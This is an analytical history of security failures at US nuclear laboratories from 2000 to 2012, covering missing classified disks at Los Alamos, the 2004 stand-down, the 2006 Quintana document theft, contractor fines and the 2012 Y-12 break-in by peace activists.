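In June 2000 Browne placed six managers on paid leave, but he soon called the two most senior back to work. That September the university proposed penalties, which were not yet final, for people at many levels, mainly because of the three-week delay. Officials told William Broad of the New York Times that those facing penalties included the head of the laboratory's NEST group, the head of its nuclear weapons programs and Browne himself. The university eventually disciplined some employees and fired none, according to CBS News' *Los Alamos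 Scientists Disciplined*, and it refused to disclose their names, their number or their penalties.

Six House Democrats urged Richardson to cancel the university's contract in June 2000. In January 2001, within days of the end of the FBI's investigation, DOE instead extended the university's contracts for Los Alamos and Livermore by three years, to September 2005. The new terms let DOE withhold some or all of the fee if the university failed to meet security requirements, and required the university to bring in outside security experts.

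Nobody has publicly established who took the drives out of the vault, when or why, whether they spent the whole time behind the copier, or whether anyone copied them. Browne told senators that computer controls introduced after the Lee case made it impossible to copy the drives at the laboratory, but he conceded that one of the 26 people with free access could have taken them home and copied them there without anyone knowing. Habiger thought throughout that human error was the most likely explanation, and the way the drives reappeared fits that view. There is no evidence of espionage, but the vault had no records that could have shown it.

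## Missing disks, the 2004 shutdown and a new contractor at Los Alamos

In November 2002, anonymous sources told reporters that managers at Los Alamos were hiding theft and fraud by employees, who had allegedly used the government's purchasing system to buy millions of dollars' worth of goods for themselves. NNSA asked DOE's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, to investigate, and the inquiry began on November 18. A week later the laboratory fired two security officials who had criticized its handling of lost and stolen property. One of them, Glenn Walp, led the Office of Security Inquiries, and the laboratory had hired him after a national search less than a year before.

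*Operations at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2003), a report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, called the firings "incomprehensible". Investigators had interviewed one of the two officials on November 20, the same date that appeared on the laboratory's memorandum justifying the dismissals. The university soon rehired both officials. In February 2003, Glenn Walp, then a consultant to the university president's office, described his time at the laboratory to a House subcommittee (*Prepared Witness Testimony of Mr. Glenn A. Walp*, 2003).

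The investigators could not substantiate the charge that managers had deliberately hidden crimes, but they found much that would discourage staff from reporting problems. In April 2002 the laboratory's finance office had warned managers about $1.3 million of missing, lost or stolen property and asked each division for a corrective plan. The laboratory withdrew the memorandum the next day, partly out of concern for employees' privacy. That autumn, officials preparing staff for a DOE inspection of computer security advised them to "resist the temptation to 'spill your guts'" and warned that handwritten notes were hard to disavow. In December, NNSA rated the laboratory's property management "excellent".

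Los Alamos counted at least 258 computers lost and 44 stolen in fiscal years 1999 to 2002, plus 61 that it could not locate. Its computer office concluded that none had held classified information. The Inspector General did not check this conclusion. Walp had complained earlier that year that the people who wrote up such losses never asked what was on the machines.

### Drives and disks reported missing from 2002 to early 2004

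After two hard drives went missing in 2000, Los Alamos put bar codes on its portable storage devices. In an annual audit in the autumn of 2002, it could not find a hard drive containing classified data. Unnamed sources told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that staff had put the bar code on the drive's holder instead of on the drive. Only the holder turned up later. According to POGO's *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*, the laboratory told DOE headquarters only that "media" was missing and at one point claimed, without evidence, that it had destroyed the drive, and DOE never investigated. If POGO's sources were right, this was the most worrying of the cases before July 2004, and it seems to have received the least attention.

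In December 2003 the laboratory announced that it had lost track of ten classified disks. Nine were floppy disks and one was a large-capacity disk, according to the Associated Press (2004). Managers halted work in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Division. Officials thought staff might have destroyed the disks as planned but failed to log it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. In May 2004 another inventory found one item missing. A laboratory spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Classified Disk Is Missing at Arms Lab* that this item had also been due for destruction.

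These eleven items probably reflected errors in the records, not losses. But a laboratory that cannot show it destroyed a disk cannot rule out that someone took it. Staff at Sandia also reported a missing floppy disk, which a military organization had supplied, on June 30, 2004, according to Sandia Labs.

### Two disks that never existed

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing from its Weapons Physics Directorate. Director Pete Nanos, a retired vice admiral who had taken over in 2003, told a meeting of all employees that day that "if you can't keep track of classified materials, you can't work here", according to Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* (2004). A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection.

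Nanos halted all work with classified removable media on July 15 and nearly all other work at the laboratory on July 16. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham put his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, in charge of the inquiry, alongside NNSA's administrator, Linton Brooks. On July 23 McSlarrow told every DOE site that held the more sensitive kinds of removable media to stop using them until it had counted them. Most sites were back at work within six weeks.

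Even the laboratory's supporters were losing patience. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who chaired the subcommittee that funded it, wrote to employees that Los Alamos was gaining a reputation as "both dysfunctional and untouchable" and asked those responsible to come forward. AIP's *Abraham and Domenici on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004) reproduces his letter.

Searches of the laboratory did not find the disks. By mid-August, news reports citing the FBI's investigation said the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). NNSA confirmed this in January 2005, after the university, NNSA and the FBI had investigated separately and reached the same conclusion.

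Nanos explained the error to a House subcommittee in March, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). A custodian had issued bar-code labels for disks that staff expected to make and, against the rules, had immediately entered the numbers in the inventory database. The employee who received the labels did not realize that they had to be tracked. Staff never made the disks, and they destroyed the labels without telling the custodian, so the database listed two disks that did not exist.

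The annual inventory in April 2004 should have caught the mistake, but the custodians did not carry it out properly, and two employees falsified a sheet to show that the disks were there. Their managers did not check. When staff found no disks in July, the false sheet made it look as if the disks had existed in the spring and had since disappeared.

Nanos claimed only "high confidence" in this account, and two of the people who could have said whether the disks were real had already lied about them. The account is still convincing, because three investigations agreed on it and it explains the false sheet as well as the missing disks. It also points to a more serious weakness in such inventories. Staff look for the items on a list, so they will eventually notice an entry without a disk, but a count will not reveal an extra copy if the person who made it never asked for a label.

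The laboratory dismissed three employees over the disks and suspended four without pay, including the head of the division, whom Nanos also removed from that post. Some staff thought fear of punishment was part of the problem. Betty Gunther, a union official who had worked at the laboratory for 22 years, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned* that people did not report missing items because they feared their managers and the press. "Usually, it gets found," she said. Baker and Hamilton had heard similar concerns in 2000.

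### Ten months to restart

During the shutdown, which officials called a stand-down, employees still had to come to work and review how they did their jobs. The laboratory and NNSA's local office divided its work into 384 activities and ranked them by risk, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). All 341 of the lowest-risk activities, such as office work, had resumed by August 18. Moderately hazardous work resumed between late August and December. Most of the 18 riskiest activities, including those that used nuclear materials or classified removable media, resumed between October and February. Some essential weapons work continued throughout under special supervision. The shutdown formally ended on May 27, 2005.

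The reviews found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait. Nanos said that the disks alone would not have led him to close the laboratory. He was also worried about a rise in accidents and about employees who ignored rules and then hid it. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents rose from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004, but this is weak evidence because people may have been reporting more. The accidents themselves are better evidence that his concern was justified. In March 2004, for example, a crane hit a power line and nearly killed several workers.

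NNSA's site manager supported the shutdown, although he had earlier discussed closing one facility at a time. The shutdown did not end employees' habit of not reporting problems. In June 2005 an employee inhaled acid fumes and needed hospital treatment, but did not tell managers for seven weeks.

### What the shutdown cost

Nobody knows what the shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated it at $121 million, and NNSA calculated an upper limit of $370 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate and that the laboratory's records were too poor to produce a better one. Until January 2005 the laboratory had no separate accounts for time spent on the shutdown, so both estimates depended on assumptions about what people had been doing.

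GAO illustrated the difference with an imaginary group whose labor costs $10,000 a day. Its staff spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the last high-risk activity restarted. NNSA's total also included $154 million for support costs such as administration, most of which the laboratory left out. GAO calculated that adding these costs would have raised the laboratory's figure to about $155 million, so the true cost probably lay between $155 million and $370 million. Little of this was extra spending, because most of it was pay for people who would have been on the payroll anyway but could not do their usual jobs.

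The delays fell mostly on weapons work:

- The program to extend the life of the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, finished its final design review three months late.
- Repairs to a machine that takes X-ray pictures of mock weapons as they implode fell six months behind.
- Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, a component of every nuclear weapon, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part.
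- The laboratory canceled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field without it.

By September 2005 almost all the programs had caught up, according to their managers, and the laboratory's weapons programs had changed only one major delivery date. The programs caught up partly by dropping less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyze results.

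The government paid nearly all of the bill. The university's contract entitled it to repayment of reasonable costs, and GAO agreed with NNSA that almost all of the shutdown's costs qualified. NNSA disputed $14.3 million, including $8 million for pay during the first two days, and the two sides were still negotiating in November 2005. At the March hearing, Representative Bart Stupak, who had criticized the laboratory's bar codes in 2000, asked how its culture could change if taxpayers paid for its failures.

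NNSA penalized the university mainly by cutting its fee for fiscal year 2004 from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million. NNSA (2005) called this the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory. The reduction was less than 5 percent of what the shutdown had cost, even by the laboratory's own estimate. Brooks testified that the university had always spent part of its fee on supervising the laboratory and returned the rest to the laboratory. The cut therefore probably damaged the university's reputation more than its finances.

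### Central libraries and diskless computers

The biggest change after the shutdown was that full-time custodians took charge of the disks. Previously, more than 4,500 employees had direct access to the more sensitive removable media, which they stored in 733 rooms across 89 buildings. The custodians who tracked the media often did the job part-time, with little training or authority, and they belonged to the groups whose disks they counted. The laboratory moved all of this media into 20 central libraries and 14 smaller branches, run by about 40 custodians who reported to the security division. Scientists had to check out disks and return them, and the custodians took inventory every day, although NNSA soon allowed weekly counts.

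Los Alamos also reduced its number of disks from a peak of more than 80,000 to about 35,000 after the scare of late 2003, and to about 20,000 by March 2005. Nanos hoped to have fewer than 2,000 by September 2006.

To do that, he needed to replace computers that stored secrets on removable disks. In a diskless system, classified files stay on a central server, and the user's machine cannot copy them onto anything portable. The libraries offered no such protection against authorized users. POGO had been recommending the change since 2001. In May 2004 its director, Danielle Brian, criticized DOE for planning to take another five years to make it. Brooks told the House in March 2005 that he was forming a task force to speed up the work. Glenn Podonsky, DOE's head of independent inspections, said at the same hearing that the project had been behind schedule until the month before.

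In August 2004 the Inspector General criticized the laboratory's controls over notebook computers, including those used for classified work, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors rip Los Alamos over lax PC controls* (2004).

Brooks was also unhappy with his own agency. NNSA's office at Los Alamos had known about the laboratory's safety problems in advance, but the security problems took it by surprise. He found that federal security experts at some sites spent much of their time reading reports instead of watching what the contractor did. He replaced two of the six senior security officials he had reviewed and planned a new headquarters office to check security between Podonsky's inspections, which took place every two years. Podonsky supported the idea but warned against "checkers checking checkers", which in his experience had produced many reports and little action.

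### The end of the university's monopoly

DOE decided in the spring of 2003, after the purchasing and property scandals but before the disks were reported missing, to open the University of California's Los Alamos contract to competition when it expired in September 2005. GAO later attributed the decision to broad concerns about management that the university had not adequately addressed. Mishory (2005) reported in *UC still unsure on lab* that, as of February 2005, the university had still not announced whether it would bid.

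The University of California did bid, as part of a consortium called Los Alamos National Security that also included the engineering company Bechtel and the nuclear contractor BWX Technologies. The consortium won and took over on June 1, 2006. Its president, Michael Anastasio, became the laboratory's director the same day, according to his *Testimony of Michael Anastasio* (2007). He came from Livermore, which he had directed for the university. The university therefore kept a share in running Los Alamos, with one of its own managers in charge.

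The financial incentives changed more. NNSA invited bidders to propose a maximum annual fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million, at least six times what the university could have earned in 2004. The contractor would receive 30 percent of the fee regardless of results and have to earn the rest through performance. At the bottom of the range, that put about $37 million a year at risk, compared with $5.2 million under the old contract. The new contract would run for seven years, and good performance could extend it to 20.

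GAO thought NNSA had made the extensions too easy to earn. The contractor at Los Alamos could qualify for an extra year with a performance score of 85 percent, while Sandia's needed at least 90 percent, the threshold for an "outstanding" rating. NNSA replied that a contractor would also have to meet other criteria, and that only its administrator could grant the extra year. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it doesn't answer GAO's objection, because the laboratory with the worst recent record could still qualify with a lower score.

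A larger fee can improve security only if someone outside the company measures it accurately. NNSA had rated the laboratory's property controls "excellent" during a scandal about them, and its local office had not foreseen the trouble with the disks. Brooks had promised closer supervision in 2005. But in early 2007, after the first serious breach under the new contractor, Brian complained to Congress in *Continuing Security Concerns at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* that NNSA had started a pilot program that handed oversight to the contractor itself.

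## Classified documents in a contractor employee's home in 2006

On October 17, 2006, less than five months after the consortium took over Los Alamos, police searching a home in the town for drugs seized a small computer drive. It turned out to hold classified documents from the laboratory, which had not noticed that anything was missing. The police were looking for the roommate of Jessica Quintana, a young archivist who had scanned weapons records at Los Alamos for a subcontractor, according to Fonseca (2007), in *Former Los Alamos Worker Gets Probation*.

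### The scanning project

In September 2005 Los Alamos began scanning classified papers into an electronic archive that weapon designers and researchers could search. An existing subcontractor supplied the scanners and staff, and one of its employees did most of the scanning and indexing. The project was one of 95 archiving efforts at the laboratory and finished in August 2006, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The work took place in a vault-type room that held racks of classified computers, a large collection of classified papers and a library of removable media, the kind of controlled store that Los Alamos had introduced after the 2004 shutdown.

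Quintana worked for the subcontractor, Information Assets Management, and had a Q clearance. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2007), she admitted that on July 27, 2006, she printed some classified pages at the laboratory, downloaded other classified files to a one-gigabyte thumb drive, and took everything home in a backpack. She kept some of it in a desk drawer in her bedroom. The police took the drive on October 17. Three days later, the FBI returned with a federal warrant and took the printed pages.

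Counts of the library's disks could not have revealed this, because Quintana had brought in the drive herself.

### How much she took

*Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (Friedman, 2007), the Inspector General's account to a House subcommittee, reports that police seized a flash drive with images of classified documents and that searchers also found more than 200 classified documents on paper.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico published a copy of an anonymous memo, apparently by someone who had attended an official briefing. It lists 228 double-sided sheets of classified paper and at least three thumb drives holding 408 classified documents. POGO repeated these numbers, but they remain unconfirmed, and the memo is not reliable on every point. It gives the laboratory 183 vault-type rooms, while the Inspector General counted 139.

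The official figures also differ. The plea agreement mentions a single drive. NNSA's later notice of violation listed 1,219 pages and a dozen data devices, of which 1,001 pages and four devices were classified as Secret, according to Diverse. At a hearing in January 2007, Representative Ed Whitfield held up a stack of 1,588 pages to show how much had left the vault on paper and on the drive. Some of these differences probably arise because some counts are of pages and others of documents, and because only some include the electronic files. All the official accounts support the statement that she took hundreds of pages, some of them Secret.

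### Open ports and unlocked racks

Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman asked the Inspector General to find out what DOE and its contractors had done to protect the material. Investigators interviewed more than 80 people and reported in November 2006. They concentrated on one room, but Los Alamos had more than 2,700 separate classified operations, including the 139 vault-type rooms, and many of these had the same weaknesses.

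Quintana could use her thumb drive because all the ports on the classified computers in the racks were open. In 1999, after the Lee case, Secretary Richardson's Nine-Point Plan had required "stringent controls" on ports that someone could use to download files. The instruction went to the laboratories, but neither DOE nor NNSA ever made it part of their permanent computer security policy, so inspectors had no standing rule to enforce under later Secretaries. In 2006, DOE's policies for classified systems still dated from 1999.

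Los Alamos carried out the order only in part. Some offices covered their ports with tamper-evident tape, and others disabled them with software. In March and April 2006, members of a group working on diskless computers complained by email that the laboratory had no common solution, and one of them wrote that it would be simple to plug in a recording device and copy files to it. The group sent copies of the emails to NNSA's office at Los Alamos, so both the laboratory and its federal overseers had a written warning about four months before Quintana copied files this way. The diskless program was supposed to do away with portable media, but a diskless computer with an open port can still write to a portable device.

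The same room contained an unclassified computer with open ports and an internet connection. Someone could have copied a secret file from a rack to a thumb drive and put it online without leaving the vault.

Locked racks would have kept people away from the computers' ports, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded that they would most likely have prevented the theft of the electronic files. Los Alamos had bought locking racks after a security incident in 2002, but managers later decided that a rack inside a vault-type room did not need locking if its computers contained no removable media. This was a mistake, because anyone who could reach an open port could make new removable media in minutes. System administrators also let the scanning staff reach into the racks to reset equipment, against laboratory rules, and Quintana's colleagues may have become used to seeing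 people there.

After the breach, the laboratory sealed thousands of computer ports with a glue sold for repairing engine blocks. At the January hearing, Representative Greg Walden asked why the government was buying computers with those ports.

### Printing rights and unapproved equipment

NNSA's guidance limited access to classified equipment to people who needed it for their work. Quintana's job was to scan and index, so she had no reason to print anything, but administrators routinely gave every user access to the high-speed printer on the classified network. The printer could print on both sides of the paper, and many of the pages that investigators seized were double-sided. Co-workers said the room was so noisy that they could not hear the printer running.

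The room's security plan also omitted the printer, along with several computers and three scanners that belonged to the subcontractor. Before a classified system goes into use, the laboratory has to list its equipment and assess the risks in a plan that federal officials have to approve. NNSA prohibited connecting privately owned equipment to a classified network, yet the laboratory's purchasing officials had required the subcontractor to bring its own scanners. One laboratory official had told security officers to leave cheaper devices out of their plans, and said this advice came from an NNSA official, who denied giving it. Another official thought that Los Alamos had no policy on when to update a plan, although it had issued one in August 2002.

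There is no sign that the scanners were used in the removal. They matter mainly because they were in the room for months and nobody responsible for security asked why they were there.

One reason was that the same person ran the room's computers and served as its security officer. NNSA's policy called for different people to do these jobs, but the laboratory relied on a 1999 DOE manual, which it read as allowing one person to do both. When Los Alamos surveyed its other classified systems, it found that 62 percent of the people covered by the replies could be supervising their own work. The network's more senior security officer, who was responsible for about 150 users spread over 22 square miles, seldom visited the room and had never heard of the scanning project. Other administrators tested the security plan in June 2006, a few weeks before Quintana took the documents, and missed the open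 ports and the extra equipment.

### Reviews that did not happen

NNSA's office at Los Alamos had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the contractor's classified computer systems. They read and approved security plans but told Friedman's investigators they had no time to visit the rooms and check whether the plans were accurate.

NNSA depended on Glenn Podonsky's inspectors for detailed inspections, the kind most likely to find the open ports. By 2006 the inspectors had not examined these systems for about four years, twice the normal interval. The 2004 shutdown and the change of contractor, two of the government's most drastic attempts to improve security at Los Alamos, had both contributed to the delay, the second because reviews were paused during the changeover.

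Podonsky's team finally began its inspection around the time the police found the drive. He told the subcommittee that the team gave Los Alamos its lowest set of ratings for security and emergency management since 1999 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Continuing Security Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2007). The inspectors were satisfied with the protection of nuclear material, but found that the laboratory relied too heavily on rules and procedures, and too little on physical and technical barriers, to stop a malicious insider.

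### The clearance

The Inspector General examined how Quintana got a Q clearance, but DOE blacked out nearly all of that part of the report before releasing it, and Friedman would discuss it with Congress only in closed session. Representative John Dingell, who chaired the full committee, said the case raised serious questions about how DOE dealt with "adverse information" on the people it cleared, but he did not say what the information was.

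According to the anonymous memo, Quintana was not in the laboratory's drug-testing program, which covered people who worked regularly with weapons-grade nuclear material, because she handled only documents. Friedman understood that the laboratory had since introduced random tests for all employees. If the memo is right, the laboratory followed its rules in not testing her, and the fault lay in a rule that treated access to plutonium as a greater risk than access to weapon designs. Whether DOE followed its rules when it granted her clearance is still not public.

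### One person's decision or a failed system?

The Inspector General called the security framework around the incident "seriously flawed". The report also says that one person consciously disregarded security training and evaded the controls, and that these violations "appear to have been the root cause" of the removal.

The two findings are compatible. Quintana's decision explains why the documents left the laboratory on July 27, and the flaws explain why removing them was so easy and why nobody noticed for almost 12 weeks. But "root cause" is a poor description of her decision, because investigators usually reserve the term for the underlying condition that an organization has to change to avoid a repeat. Los Alamos had more than 10,000 employees and could not count on every one of them to always obey the rules. The order to control ports existed because some insiders would not. Nearly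 all of the report's recommendations on computer security were about controls and reviews, which suggests that the report did not really treat one archivist as the problem.

The new contractor used the terms more sensibly in its analysis. It identified the employee's deliberate violation of at least 11 security requirements as the direct cause, and the laboratory's failure to manage classified work consistently as the root cause, according to the Department of Energy's *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures* (2007). The contractor was only partly criticizing itself, since most of the failures had begun under its predecessor. But DOE's investigators also concluded that proper attention from managers could have prevented the incident. In his prepared testimony in January, Friedman did not repeat the phrase "root cause" and put more emphasis on weak oversight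 by DOE and NNSA.

The emphasis on the individual still has some merit. Locked racks would have stopped the thumb drive, but Quintana handled classified paper all day, and anyone with that access can put a few pages in a bag. Only searches at the door would likely have caught her, and according to NNSA's notice of violation, the room had no physical checks to stop people from taking material out.

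### The criminal case

Quintana pleaded guilty on May 15, 2007, to one misdemeanor, the unauthorized removal and retention of classified material. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, whereas Wen Ho Lee had pleaded guilty to a charge that carried up to ten years. Quintana agreed to cooperate with investigators and take polygraph tests if asked, and prosecutors agreed not to oppose a sentence without prison. In December a magistrate judge gave her two years' probation.

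Danielle Brian of POGO told the subcommittee that, according to press reports, Quintana's lawyer had said she was behind with her work and had taken it home to get more done. Swartz, in *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced*, gives the same motive. This is plausible for someone paid to index many documents, but it does not explain why she still had them in October, two months after the project ended. She may have been afraid to bring them back, or have forgotten about them.

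Prosecutors did not accuse her of showing or giving the documents to anyone. The Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information* (2007) mentions neither a motive nor a recipient. The light sentence also suggests that the FBI found no evidence of a sale, although prosecutors can have other reasons for accepting a plea in a case involving classified information. Friedman warned in January 2007 that the full extent of the damage might never be known. The thumb drive could easily have been copied during the weeks it spent in a house that the police had reason to search for drugs.

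### The fines

In July 2007 NNSA proposed to fine the University of California $3 million, the largest penalty of its kind the Energy Department had ever assessed, according to Government Technology. It proposed only $300,000 for the new contractor, Los Alamos National Security, although Quintana had taken the documents eight weeks after the university handed over the laboratory. NNSA also found more violations by the new contractor (seven) than by the university (five), but it reasoned that the weaknesses dated from the university's time and that the new contractor had merely failed to correct them.

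The university objected that it was no longer in charge on July 27 and that Quintana had worked for a subcontractor. The subcontractor argument is weak, since a contractor that can hire others to handle secrets also has to supervise them. The argument about timing is stronger, but the scanning project had started under the university, as had the practices that left the ports open and the racks unlocked. When the new contractor took over, it listed computer security as an inherited problem that it could not afford to fix quickly. The university had implemented only a small fraction of NNSA's computer security requirements.

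NNSA confirmed the $3 million fine in September, and the university took the first step toward challenging it in court. In a December settlement, the university agreed to pay $2.8 million, accept responsibility for the violations and drop its request for judicial review, according to NNSA (2007). The university said it would pay from its revenue under the laboratory management contract, the Daily Nexus reported.

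Accounts differ on whether the new contractor paid the smaller fine of $300,000. A laboratory spokesman told reporters in 2007 that it already had, but another article in the Daily Nexus says the government dropped the fine from the final notice. The spokesman is the better source because he spoke for the organization that had to pay. The student newspaper may have been describing the university's final notice, which would not have covered another company's fine.

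Both fines were small compared with the money at stake in the new contract. Representative Joe Barton put the new contractor's maximum annual fee at $73.28 million, so the $300,000 fine was about 0.4 percent of it. Only about $3 million of the fee depended on security performance. Friedman agreed with Barton that this was not "serious money" and recommended meaningful cuts in contractors' fees after violations.

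Bodman also issued a compliance order on July 12, 2007, with a possible penalty of $100,000 a day for each violation. It set deadlines for the contractor to review every security deficiency reported since 1999, start inspecting people as they entered and left vault-type rooms, and implement all of NNSA's computer security policies. It also required a working prototype of a "Super" vault-type room, which would combine classified work and storage so that the laboratory could close some of its other rooms. The Daily Bruin (2007) reported that Los Alamos accepted the investigators' conclusions and said it had already taken steps to address many of them.

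### A new administrator and the email lapse of 2007

Linton Brooks, NNSA's administrator, lost his job in January 2007. Brian told the House subcommittee that Brooks's superiors had asked him to resign, and linked this to NNSA's failure to correct its security problems. Besides the Quintana case, Brooks faced complaints about NNSA's handling of a data theft. A hacker had stolen the names and Social Security numbers of 1,502 people who worked at NNSA's service center in Albuquerque, and the agency had waited about ten months after discovering the theft before it told them. Barton said Brooks had not told the Secretary of Energy either.

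In July 2006, the Inspector General had called DOE's response to that theft "largely dysfunctional" and said that NNSA's position as a separate organization inside the department had complicated matters. Barton and senior members of both parties now introduced a bill to transfer responsibility for security from NNSA back to the Secretary, which would have undone part of the 1999 reform.

Subcommittee members also disagreed with Friedman about the new contractor. He asked them to wait until June 2007, a year after it started, before considering anything radical. Barton replied that he could not see what was new about the contractor, since the university still had half of the consortium.

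Another serious lapse soon followed in early 2007, when senior officials connected with the consortium sent classified information about nuclear weapons over unsecured email. The incident received the most serious rating for security violations, according to eWEEK's *Los Alamos Security Contractor Fumbles Nuclear Weapons Data*. NNSA did not tell Dingell's committee about it, even though the committee held hearings on security at Los Alamos on January 30 and April 20. Dingell wrote to Bodman on June 14 to demand an explanation. A source told eWEEK that NNSA could say little because the material was classified, but the committee had already met in closed session to discuss the Quintana case, so classification does not explain why NNSA failed to inform it.

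Gluing USB ports shut does not prevent this kind of lapse, because a person who knows a secret can type it into an email on any computer. Training and the threat of punishment offer some protection, but both depend on senior people following the rules themselves.

### Would the repairs last?

When Representative Bart Stupak asked why Los Alamos kept having such problems, Friedman said its managers began with good principles and new procedures but did not follow through. GAO examined that problem in 2008 and found progress. The laboratory had more than two dozen projects under way, most intended to reduce its classified holdings or protect them better. It had 111 vault-type rooms and about 4,300 of the more sensitive disks and drives, far fewer than in 2005 but still more than twice the former director's target for 2006.

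Other weaknesses had received too little attention. Some of the laboratory's 60,000 or so classified weapon parts were in unapproved containers, and it still had no reliable way to make sure that staff finished the repairs they had promised. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) also cast doubt on the arrangements that were supposed to make the improvements last:

- The work under Bodman's compliance order would end in December 2008.
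- The contractor assurance system, under which the contractor measures its own performance and reports the results to federal officials, was not yet fully in place, and its measures might not work well.
- NNSA's annual performance plans, which determined the contractor's fee, did too little to reward long-term improvement.

GAO recommended a long-term security plan backed by funding. NNSA commented generally on the report but did not respond to the recommendations. Los Alamos cited a fall in security incidents since 2005, according to Snodgrass (2008), in *GAO*. The fall is encouraging, but the figures include only detected incidents, and the laboratory had not detected Quintana's.

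In September 2008 GAO told Congress that the laboratory's ability to sustain its improvements in physical security was "unproven", because it had apparently failed to sustain them between the 2004 incident and the 2006 breach. NNSA's local office might also still lack the staff and training to supervise the laboratory properly. A year later GAO recommended that the laboratory scan every system connected to its classified computer network for vulnerabilities, mark the classification of files and inventory everything stored on the network, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009). Los Alamos had balked at the cost of a similar inventory of its secret weapon data in 2000.

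## The break-in at the Y-12 uranium plant in 2012

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three unarmed peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and painted slogans on the building that holds the country's main supply of highly enriched uranium. They took nothing. The plant's managers and their federal overseers already knew that security equipment was broken and that the backlog of repairs was growing, but the plant had excellent security ratings. NNSA relied on the plant's contractor to measure its own performance. In 2008 GAO had doubted that NNSA could rely on the same kind of arrangement at Los Alamos.

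### Three activists and a uranium store

Megan Rice was an 82-year-old Catholic nun. Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57, were Army veterans, and both had earlier convictions for damaging government property, according to the appeals court's opinion in their case, *USA v. Megan Rice* (Kethledge, 2015). They called themselves Transform Now Plowshares, after the verse in Isaiah about beating swords into plowshares. They opposed all nuclear weapons, and a fellow campaigner said they were also protesting a multibillion-dollar uranium processing plant that the government planned to build at Y-12. In remarks that Commonweal reprinted, Rice said her only misgiving was that she had waited 70 years to stage such a protest.

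Y-12 dates from the Second World War, when it processed the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The activists targeted its Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, a windowless white building surrounded by guard towers. The building cost about half a billion dollars and held enough uranium for thousands of weapons, according to The New York Times' *The Nun Who Broke Into the Nuclear Sanctum* (2012).

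### The night of July 28

The three approached over Pine Ridge, a wooded hill beside the plant. One of the men had taped over his flashlight to show only a sliver of light, according to the Washington Post narrative excerpted in Nieman Storyboard's *The Prophets of Oak Ridge*. They passed signs warning that guards could shoot intruders, and cut the fences with bolt cutters. The Inspector General counted three fences around the uranium store, while the appeals court counted four, probably because it included a boundary fence farther out.

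The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Unprecedented security breach at the key U.S. HEU storage facility* (2012) noted that early reports disagreed about how long the activists were inside and whether the sensors had detected them. The activists told friends they had spent more than two hours in the restricted area. POGO's *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades* reported that a guard reached them about 20 minutes after they arrived at the building. Both figures may be right, because the longer one includes a walk of nearly half a mile in the dark.

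The uranium store stood behind a double fence with sensors and cameras. The sensors worked, and the guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off. But an alarm shows only that something has disturbed the fence, so someone has to look at the spot, through a fixed camera or in person, to find out what it was.

The fullest account of what the guards did comes from the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which Inspector General Gregory Friedman sent to the Secretary of Energy a month after the break-in. Nobody promptly sent an officer to check the fence. One officer, at a post inside the building next to where the activists came through, looked for the cause of the alarm with a camera that could turn and zoom. NNSA's rules forbade this unless the camera was locked in position,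 partly because an intruder can watch which way a moving camera points and stay out of its view. The camera showed the activists cutting their way in, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of a gun port or window.

At the wall the activists hung banners and crime-scene tape, splashed human blood, painted antiwar slogans and sang hymns. They also struck a corner of the building with small hammers. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning. NNSA questioned this excuse. Plant officials confirmed that roofers and repair crews worked in the early morning, but said that managers and the guard company had to approve the work first. Friedman's staff could not reconcile the two accounts.

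A supervisor finally sent an officer by cell phone, although the site's rules made encrypted radio the main channel. The officer drove up and briefly stayed in his vehicle to take another call from the supervisor. He told investigators he noticed the activists only when they walked up to him and "surrendered." They offered him bread and read him a prepared message. He did not draw his gun or keep it safely out of their reach, and he let them walk around and take things from their backpacks. When a supervisor arrived and told him to provide cover while the supervisor put on protective gear, he kept looking elsewhere. The supervisor then detained the three activists, and another officer locked down the protected area. Special agents from the Inspector General's office later formally arrested them.

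### Would the inner defenses have held?

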